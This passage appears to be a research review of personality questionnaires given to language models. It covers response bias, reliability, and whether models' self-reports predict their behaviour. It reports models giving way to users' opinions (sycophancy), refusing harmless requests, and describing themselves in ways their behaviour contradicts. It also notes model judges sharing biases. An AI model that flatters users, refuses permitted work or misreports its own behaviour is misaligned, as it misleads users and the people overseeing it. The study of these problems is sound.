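The −0.95 result extends the finding from personality to risk, and from questionnaires to tasks. It also suggests that replacing self-reports with multiple-choice decisions does not avoid response bias. However, it is not independent proof that bias dominates, because the arithmetic in the alpha table produces such a pattern whenever bias dominates.

More capable models were less biased, but still biased. Among the open-weight models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. On an index that covers both personality and risk, proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open-weight models 0.48, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. This comparison favours people, because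 averaging their answers into one profile cancels out biases in opposite directions. Because only ten of the models were proprietary, the 81 to 90 per cent figure mainly describes the open-weight ones.

### The same pattern under ten prompting conditions

To check whether a particular way of asking had caused the pattern, Meyer and colleagues varied three features of the procedure:

- **Context:** each item in a fresh conversation, or with the earlier items visible.
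- **Reading the answer:** text restricted to the valid options, or the probabilities of the next token.
- **Option order:** the standard answer scale, or the whole scale reversed.

These make eight combinations. In two further conditions, the researchers put a real person's earlier answers in the prompt and read the model's probabilities for the next answer. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. It was also nearly the same for models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

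This matters because several prompting remedies consist of choosing one of these settings. Restricting the output and showing earlier answers can both make large models' answers steadier, but neither removed the pattern here. A researcher could adopt both, get steadier scores and a high alpha on a forward-keyed questionnaire, and still be measuring mostly response bias.

The ten conditions left out some possible remedies, including personas, honesty instructions and reworded items. Only the open-weight models were tested in all ten. The proprietary models answered in the standard condition, with reasoning both on and off for the personality inventory. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a persona or an extended reasoning step would reduce the bias in the strongest models.

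### Reversing the scale on half the items

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the statements, which is easier than writing new reverse-keyed ones, but they did not test this. Reversing the scale for every statement, as they did in some conditions, leaves all the answers biased in the same direction. Reversing it for half would make the biases in the two halves counteract each other.

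The method seems suited to cases like a hypothetical questionnaire with only forward-keyed statements about extraversion. A 5 means "agree strongly" on the normal scale and "disagree strongly" on the reversed scale.

| How the model answers | Reply on the normal scale | Reply on the reversed scale | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replies 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Agrees with every statement | 4 | 2 | 4 |
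| Consistently describes itself as extraverted | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The method exposes the first model, whose preference for a number now cancels out. It can't distinguish the second from the third, because a model that agrees with everything will choose whichever number means "agree". Only a statement such as "Tends to be quiet" can separate those two. Reversing half the scales could correct for a preference for a digit or a position, but acquiescence (agreeing whatever the statement says) still requires balanced content. A questionnaire could use both, with half the items of each kind on the reversed scale.

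### Little variation is not the same as no trait

The 81 to 90 per cent figure describes differences between models and is less informative about any one model. Suppose three models all have a conscientiousness of 4.0 and differ only in bias, at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Their forward means are 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, and their reverse means are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The two sets correlate perfectly, so the method attributes all the variation to bias, even though every model has a clear and stable trait.

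The share of variation due to bias also depends on how much the trait varies within the group. For example, bias might have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both people and models, while the trait has one of 0.8 in people but 0.12 in models, perhaps because developers train models to be similar assistants. Bias would then account for 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.64), or 12 per cent, of the variation in people and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0144), or 86 per cent, in models. Both figures fall within the reported ranges, even though bias varies equally in the two groups.

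Meyer and colleagues partly answer this objection. They estimated absolute levels of bias as well as shares, and most models were more biased than people. The models also clustered near the midpoint of every trait, whereas models that all shared a strong trait would have clustered away from it. Still, the data can't show whether a model near the midpoint has a moderate trait or answers without regard to the items' content.

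The researchers' use of temperature zero may also exaggerate the bias. Suppose a model's most likely reply is always 4, with a probability of 0.5. On forward-keyed items, its other possible replies are 5 (probability 0.4) and 3 (0.1), and on reverse-keyed items they are 3 (0.3) and 2 (0.2). At temperature zero it always replies 4, which gives a trait estimate of 3.0 and a bias of 1.0. Over many random samples, its replies would average 4.3 on forward-keyed items and 3.3 on reverse-keyed items, which gives a trait estimate of 3.5 and a bias of 0.8. The researchers think it implausible that random sampling would change their results substantially, given the size of the effects, but they didn't test this.

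A related study by one of the same researchers found stable differences between models after removing this kind of bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as morality, arousal and concreteness. They divided the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's overall tendency to rate high or low, its unusual ratings of particular words, and noise. The unusual ratings accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, and the best predictor of a model's unusual ratings on one quality was its own unusual ratings on the others. The models were rating words rather than describing themselves, and the study varied the words much more than the prompts. But the result shows that a large bias can exist alongside real differences, which is a reason not to treat the questionnaire findings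 as proof that models have no stable tendencies.

### Newer models, and scales that pass the test

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* provides an independent check with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 25 models answered each BFI item 30 times, with random sampling at a temperature of 1. For extraversion, alpha was 0.167 on all eight items but 0.932 on the five forward-keyed items alone, which a researcher using only those five would have reported as excellent reliability.

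Response bias dominated only one of the five traits in this sample. The other four had alphas of 0.63 to 0.80. Agreeableness and conscientiousness each have nine items, four of them reverse-keyed, so bias alone would make their alphas negative. Their actual alphas of 0.63 and 0.72 mean that the models differed in how they responded to the items' content, though some of that difference may be socially desirable responding.

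The same study also built new scales from statements about how language models behave, such as adding unrequested context. Three of its five scales kept enough items of both kinds for a meaningful comparison. Their alphas were 0.94 to 0.97, and scores from the two kinds of item differed by at most 0.22 points, so high consistency is possible without much bias. However, the alphas are high partly because the researcher kept only items that correlated well in these 25 models, and a different set of models might give lower ones.

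The IPIP-NEO's keying is close to balanced, so response bias can't explain the alphas above 0.9 that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained from some instruction-tuned models, whose answers varied with the personas in their prompts. Bias would, however, produce negative alphas like those they obtained from untuned models.

Plisiecki and colleagues offer another explanation for why models' scores on different questionnaires are correlated. Three raters judged 300 of the questionnaire items on several qualities, including how desirable it would look to agree with an item and how far it described inner experience. Both helped predict how strongly an item related to the main dimension on which the 50 models differed. If that dimension were only a preference for high numbers, the content of the items shouldn't have mattered. But the ratings explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between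 items, so a response bias may also contribute.

### Do models lean towards "no"?

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, so researchers expected models trained on human text to do the same. Braun (2025) tested this in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, using classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

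In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no question 31 to 203 per cent more often than they chose the equivalent label. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The table gives the English counts out of 3,394 questions. "Valid" and "void" stand for whichever labels a task used.

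| Model | "Void", neutral | "No" to "do you agree it is valid?" | "Valid", neutral | "No" to "do you disagree it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,115 | 2,915 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 1,978 | 2,704 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 837 | 2,985 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,105 | 1,768 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 1,977 | 2,129 | 1,476 |

The last column doesn't support that conclusion well. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question means that the clause is valid, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of "valid" answers. Braun compares it with the number of "void" answers instead. Relative to the number of "valid" answers, "no" became less common in all five models.

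As with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a consistent model should say "no" to exactly one of the two questions about each clause, giving 3,394 "no" answers in total. GPT-4o gave 3,453, a very slight lean towards "no". The other four models gave between 2,374 and 2,712, a lean towards "yes" unless the double negative confused them. More clearly, all five models rejected the suggested label more often than in the neutral version, where that label came first and they may have chosen it more often for that reason.

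The questions also concerned legal texts, not the models themselves, so the answers are weak evidence about personality questionnaires. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", which fits the two-sided bias that Meyer and colleagues found. If the direction of the bias varies between models, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. They have to estimate each model's bias separately, which again requires items of both kinds.

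### When the items don't group as they do in people

Reverse-keyed items test for one fault. Factor analysis checks more broadly whether the items meant to measure one trait vary together and separately from the items for other traits. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*.

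They first measured agreement bias on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire by taking the average score on forward-keyed items and subtracting the average score on reverse-keyed items after flipping. The difference, which is twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two, compared with an average near zero among more than a million people. GPT-4's figure was higher than 89 per cent of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

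The models then answered the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different personas. In people, the items form five distinct groups, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced these groups, and only GPT-4 showed even a limited separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The next table compares alpha with the comparative fit index, which shows how well an assumed structure explains the answers. Researchers usually want an index of at least 0.95. The figures are averages over the five traits, from runs in which the models could see their earlier answers.

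| Respondents | Alpha | Fit, one factor per trait | Fit, three facets per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Llama 2's answers have the highest alpha but the worst fit to a structure with one factor per trait. GPT-4's answers fit that structure about as well as people's do, though neither fits well. Using three facets per trait improves the fit for people but worsens it for GPT-4. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha can't be interpreted as reliability when the structure it assumes doesn't fit. The personas may be partly responsible for the poor fit, because statements such as "I love to hike" provide little basis for a model's answers to vary on all five traits.

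Later studies have found similar problems. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites other work in which factor models from human data fit language models' answers poorly. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 10 of 37 models simulating Lithuanian employees matched the human structure of a work-engagement questionnaire no better than chance. This mismatch most directly affects comparisons between models and people. According to *Position* (2025), such comparisons are valid only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that the same level of a trait leads to the same pattern of answers in both groups. Without it, an agreeableness score of 4.2 doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

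Serapio-García and colleagues argue that their study did not need a factor analysis because they used established tests, and because a score can be sound without one if it is reliable and relates to other measures as expected. Their exploratory analysis did find clearer structure in larger and instruction-tuned models. Their argument is reasonable for a score that only has to predict something, but the case for the score then depends on the other measures. If those measures are also questionnaires with mostly forward-keyed items, the same response bias can produce the expected correlations.

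## Do steadier self-reports predict what the model does?

So far, making a model's self-reports steadier has done little to make them better at predicting its behaviour. Answers about one specific behaviour predict it better than answers to broad personality questions, but much of that advantage disappears when the model answers the questions in one conversation and acts in another.

There are no known correct answers for a default model's questionnaire, so the main outside check on its self-description is its behaviour. For example, a researcher can count how often the model changes its answer when a user disagrees. If models that rate themselves as more agreeable behave no differently from other models, their scores may not measure agreeableness.

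### How much should a self-report predict?

Even in people, a broad trait predicts a single act only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the correlation between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, or about 4 per cent of the variation. An extraverted person may stay at home tonight because of a cold or a deadline, though such circumstances tend to cancel out over a year of evenings. People's stated intentions about a particular behaviour predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47, or 22 per cent of the variation. A weak correlation between a language model's self-report and its behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that the self-report is uninformative.

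Unreliable measurement also weakens a correlation. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of the self-report × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Suppose the underlying correlation between self-report and behaviour is 0.4 and the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.6. If a prompting method reduces noise enough to raise the reliability of the self-report from 0.5 to 0.97, the observed correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.31. If the underlying correlation is zero, the observed one stays at zero however steady the self-report becomes.

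### Personality scores and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, looked for links between self-reports and behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models completed the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation. They also did tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion).

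Instruction tuning made the self-reports steadier. In the six smaller models that the researchers could compare with their untuned versions, Big Five scores varied about 40 per cent less after tuning. But only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers counted every link, significant or not, only Qwen3 235B matched the human direction clearly more often than chance, at 82 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 64 per cent for Claude.

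The researchers then told the models to be agreeable or self-regulated, using three styles of persona prompt, and tested how well each self-report and behavior score predicted whether a persona was present. The personas changed the models' self-reports far more than their behavior. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of an agreeable persona by roughly 40 to 80, while the same increase in sycophantic behavior multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.38. Risk-taking behavior did not reliably predict the self-regulated persona.

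The persona result is stronger evidence than the result for default models. Without a trait persona, each model's scores varied only with the temperature, a general system prompt and the random run. The analysis therefore tested whether a model gave way more often in settings where it rated itself slightly more agreeable. If those small differences in ratings were mostly noise, they would be unlikely to predict behaviour.

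### Asking about one behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, tested whether broad questions and separate conversations had caused the poor result. They replaced the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's attitude to it, the expectations they feel from others, their sense of control and their intention. Each question names the act and its setting. One item for a card game begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then names the game and the number of rounds.

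The 11 models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large. The questions for each task covered two strategies.

| Task | What the model did | Strategies in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds, where more cards meant larger gains and a greater risk of loss | Avoiding losses, or seeking gains |
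| Sycophancy | Judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged them again after a user suggested the opposite answer | Independent judgement, or deferring when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answered 30 factual questions and rated its confidence twice | Calibrated confidence, or stable confidence |
| Implicit bias | Assigned words to one of two social groups, in six domains | Unbiased sorting, or fast and intuitive sorting |

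The researchers tested each model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt for each strategy, which gave 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. They did not prompt the model to be consistent. They scored how well its behaviour fitted the strategy in the questions, and correlated that score with how strongly it had endorsed the strategy.

When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the correlation averaged 0.25 over all four tasks and 0.40 with the implicit bias task excluded. The researchers had expected implicit bias to differ, because people's automatic associations often don't match their intentions. On the other three tasks, the best Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

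The next table shows the strongest link for each task in three set-ups. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in the shared conversation correlated with its behaviour in a separate one.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Agreement of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
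| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the Big Five favours the specific questions. Those questions named one strategy in half of the runs and another in the rest, which gave the models a reason to vary their answers. The BFI was the same every time, and most of the variation in its scores was noise. Under identical settings, openness scores from two conversations correlated at only 0.01. Noise can't fully explain why openness didn't predict behaviour, though, because it still didn't when personas raised that correlation to 0.61.

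The Big Five may be more useful for comparing models with one another. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game, as neurotic people tend to. But this was one of eight such comparisons across only 11 models, and the only other significant result was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

### Priming or a common cause?

A model's self-report can match its behaviour in the same conversation for two reasons. The questionnaire may change what the model does next, which psychologists call priming, or a learned tendency may affect both the model's answers and its actions. Putting the task in a new conversation removes the priming but not the learned tendency.

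For sycophancy, the evidence suggests that the questionnaire primes the models' behaviour. The models almost never gave way to the user after questions about independent judgement, but they did so 43 per cent of the time after questions about deferring and 55 per cent of the time in a new conversation with no questionnaire. A safety auditor who asked about independence and then tested for it in the same conversation would conclude that these models were hardly sycophantic.

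Completing the BFI also changed the models' behaviour, although it mentions none of the tasks. Models that had just completed it gave way 17 per cent of the time instead of 55 per cent, and turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Keeping the questionnaire and the task in one conversation can therefore distort the behaviour used to check the answers.

For honesty, the link between self-reports and behavior mostly held across separate conversations, which Kocielnik and colleagues interpret as a sign of a common cause. But the average correlation of 0.53 comes largely from three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven others had 0.15 or less. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

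Even the high correlations contain less information than 54 observations would suggest. For every task except the card game, the observations form two clusters, one for each strategy, and the correlation reflects the gap between them. This invented example shows how a model that never changes its behaviour can produce such a gap.

| Strategy in the questions | Endorsement, 1 to 7 | Fit of the behaviour, 0 to 1 |
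|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 6 | 0.8 |
| Stable confidence | 4 | 0.5 |
| Unbiased sorting | 6 | 0.2 |
| Intuitive sorting | 3 | 0.8 |

If every run gives these values, the correlation is 1 for honesty and −1 for implicit bias. In the honesty task, the model has correctly picked which of two descriptions fits it better, but a model that guessed would get this single choice right half the time.

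The example also suggests a simpler explanation for the negative correlation on implicit bias. A model that always endorses unbiased sorting but always sorts by stereotype would produce the same number. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compare the result to people whose effort to suppress a bias makes it stronger. The model's behaviour was almost identical in both set-ups, and the correlation between changes in endorsement and changes in the raw bias score was only 0.16. On either explanation, the self-reports were fairly steady but contradicted the behaviour, which was very steady.

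The card game is the only task where the link also appeared among runs that asked about the same strategy. The link rose from 0.22 to 0.46 when the researchers compared each setting's answers about the two strategies, which removes the effect of a general tendency to give high or low ratings. However, the original link was weak, and it fell to 0.12 in separate conversations.

The average of 0.40 is close to the human figure of 0.47, but the two measure different things. Studies of people test whether those with stronger intentions act on them more than others do, while this experiment mostly tested whether one model's behaviour fits the strategy it prefers. The experiment's figures are also less certain than they look, because runs of the same model tend to be similar. For sycophancy, treating every run as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.53. A regression that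 allows for the similarity gives a corresponding estimate of 0.53, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.98.

### Why personas steadied the reports but not the behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 personas. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations, raising the correlation for intentions from 0.53 to 0.67. But the link between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations did not appear in any model that had lacked it, and it weakened in the two that had it, from 0.65 to 0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B.

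This is probably because a persona helps the model more with the questionnaire than with the task. A gallery owner who exhibits rock photography is probably open to new experiences, so the model can use that description to rate openness similarly in each conversation. The same description implies almost nothing about how many cards to turn over. If so, the answers are steadier because the prompt is more informative, and there is no reason to expect the model's behaviour to match them.

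This also limits the experiment, because personas more relevant to the tasks might have changed the behaviour. But Han and colleagues used personas that described the relevant trait, and those barely affected sycophancy or risk-taking either. Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas can affect how a model writes social media posts, so the failure may be limited to the choices a model makes.

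### A questionnaire written for models

The Big Five describe differences between people, but models may differ in other ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests whether questions about typical model behaviour do better. Its author wrote 240 statements to rate and 60 scenarios with four possible responses, covering behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and agreeing too readily with users. The 25 models answered each of these 300 items 30 times, as they did with the BFI.

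Factor analysis of the rated statements produced five traits and kept 100 items. The traits are responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (original and opinionated replies), and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help).

To measure behaviour, the researcher sent each of the 25 models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, for a total of 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits. Three model judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) rated the full set, except that none rated replies from its own company's models. The table gives each scale's Cronbach's alpha and the correlations across the 25 models.

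| Trait | Alpha | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.974 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.936 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.930 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.940 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Every scale's alpha is at least 0.93, although response bias may have raised the alphas for boldness and verbosity because those scales kept few reverse-keyed items. The average correlation between the self-reports and human ratings is 0.09. People and model judges agreed fairly well about most traits, so the human ratings were not simply noise.

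In the most telling case, guardedness, self-reports correlated at 0.98 between two halves of the runs, and the human ratings had a reliability of 0.62. By the formula above, the observed correlation between the two could be at most √(0.98 × 0.62), or about 0.78. It was −0.14, or −0.18 after correcting for unreliability. More runs would not help, because the self-reports were already almost perfectly repeatable.

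The mismatch was large for some models. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

With only 25 models, the result for any one trait is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16. The interval for the average over the five traits runs from −0.07 to 0.18. This rules out a moderate link overall, but a single trait could still have one.

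Verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71 per cent of the maximum that the measures' reliability allows, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.70, includes zero. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts. Self-reported verbosity predicted offers of further help (0.35) better than the number of words in a reply (0.12), so models may describe their habit of adding extras more accurately than the length of their replies.

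Switching from rated statements to scenarios may not give a better measurement. On matching topics, the ranking of models from the scenarios had almost no relation to the ranking from the rated statements (average correlation −0.07), so at least one of the two formats must be a poor guide to how the models differ.

### When another model is the judge

The results for responsiveness show a risk in using models to check other models. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings, so a researcher who had used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. One possible reason for the gap is that the self-reports and the judges' ratings reflect the same idea of a good assistant, which doesn't quite match what people notice.

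The evidence for such a shared bias is suggestive. The difference between the correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 was significant at p = 0.04, without correction for the other tests. If one common quality explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the correlation between self-reports and judges' scores.

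The judges' bias was clearer when they rated verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with a reply's word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Averaging over several judges, like averaging over several prompts, does not remove any bias they share.

An observer model can still describe a model better than the model describes itself. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, gave observer models a relationship to the model they were assessing, such as friend, family member or coworker, and had them interact with it before rating its Big Five traits. The observers' ratings were closer to human judgements than the self-reports were. Averaging ratings across observers made them more reliable, up to about five to seven observers. The comparison with human judgements makes this result convincing, since agreement among the observers alone could have come from a shared bias.

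### Real requests and real users

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tests models in situations closer to ordinary use than card games or moral dilemmas. It compares their questionnaire scores with how they respond to 104 real queries, taken from conversations with chatbots and from advice columns and forums. Each query came with five possible replies. In earlier research, people had completed questionnaires and rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, so the researchers knew which replies appealed to agreeable people, for example.

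The researchers then calculated how probable each reply was for eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. An agreeable model should assign higher probability to replies that agreeable people prefer. They ranked the Big Five traits by these probabilities and compared this ranking with the BFI's. The rank correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.77 between the full BFI and a ten-item version. For ten personal values, such as benevolence and power, the two correlations were 0.31 and 0.74.

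A ranking of five traits is a rough measure, and the figures for individual models ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The method also uses fixed replies that the models didn't write. To address this, the researchers had each model generate ten replies of its own to each query. The most probable fixed reply typically ranked fourth in probability among those ten, so the model might plausibly have written at least one of the fixed replies in most cases.

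Personas again affected the questionnaire more predictably than the behaviour. Seven of the models answered as members of eight demographic groups, such as older people or people with right-wing views. The researchers compared the resulting shifts in values with the differences between these groups in a European survey, using a similarity score of 1 for the same pattern, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite pattern. The score averaged 0.60 on the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 for the probabilities of replies. The personas did change those probabilities, but not in the way the human groups differ.

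Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o for *Can LLM “Self-report”?*. Each chatbot's prompt set one Big Five trait extremely high or low and gave it a job, such as interviewing candidates, planning travel or giving social support. Each chatbot completed three personality questionnaires, and then one person talked to it and rated its personality.

The three questionnaires agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.85, but their correlation with the users' ratings was 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for every other trait. The chatbot's job also mattered. Among the job interviewers, users gave the highly agreeable chatbots an average of 4.20 for agreeableness and the disagreeable ones 1.57, but the corresponding averages for extraversion were 3.70 and 3.40. An interviewer that has to follow a list of topics may have little opportunity to seem extraverted or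 reserved.

These correlations are higher than most of those for default models. This is unsurprising, because the prompts described the traits in extreme terms and influenced both the questionnaire answers and the conversations. However, only one person rated each chatbot, and a single rating is noisy, so the self-reports may match what users generally perceive more closely than these figures suggest.

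### Are the instruments to blame?

Researchers have probably missed some of the models' consistent tendencies by using the wrong questions or tasks, which would explain part of the gap between what models report and what they do. Within a conversation, specific questions matched behaviour better than the Big Five did. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, the reworded items, which gave fewer clues about their purpose, also agreed better on average with the models' replies, for both values and personality. Some of the original mismatch may therefore come from models recognising what an item measures and giving the expected answer.

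It is harder to blame the whole gap on instruments designed for people, because the 300 items written for models produced more repeatable scores but still failed to predict four of the five traits. The real queries were also related to what the questionnaires measure. In a test on people whose data the researchers had set aside, questionnaire scores predicted which replies a person would find similar to their own thinking, a link that was weak in the models.

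The mismatch between questions and tasks is a stronger objection to the study of 25 models. Its questionnaire statements describe a model's typical behaviour, but it measured that behaviour with only 20 prompts. Raters judged every reply on all five traits, although the researcher had chosen only four prompts to bring out each one. The researcher had also originally written the prompts for a different list of traits. Correcting for unreliable ratings can't make up for prompts that give a model little occasion to be guarded or bold. The models' inaccurate descriptions of their own guardedness might match their behaviour better across several hundred varied requests.

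Kocielnik and colleagues matched the questions to the task much more closely, but most of their models still failed once the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. Better questions are therefore not enough for those models, though three of them described their handling of confidence well. The experiment included 11 models, too few to show much about whether specific questions reveal which model is more sycophantic or takes more risks, which someone choosing between models would want to know. Testing this would require specific questions, separate conversations and more models. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reliably confirming a correlation as large as the one for verbosity would take about 50 models.
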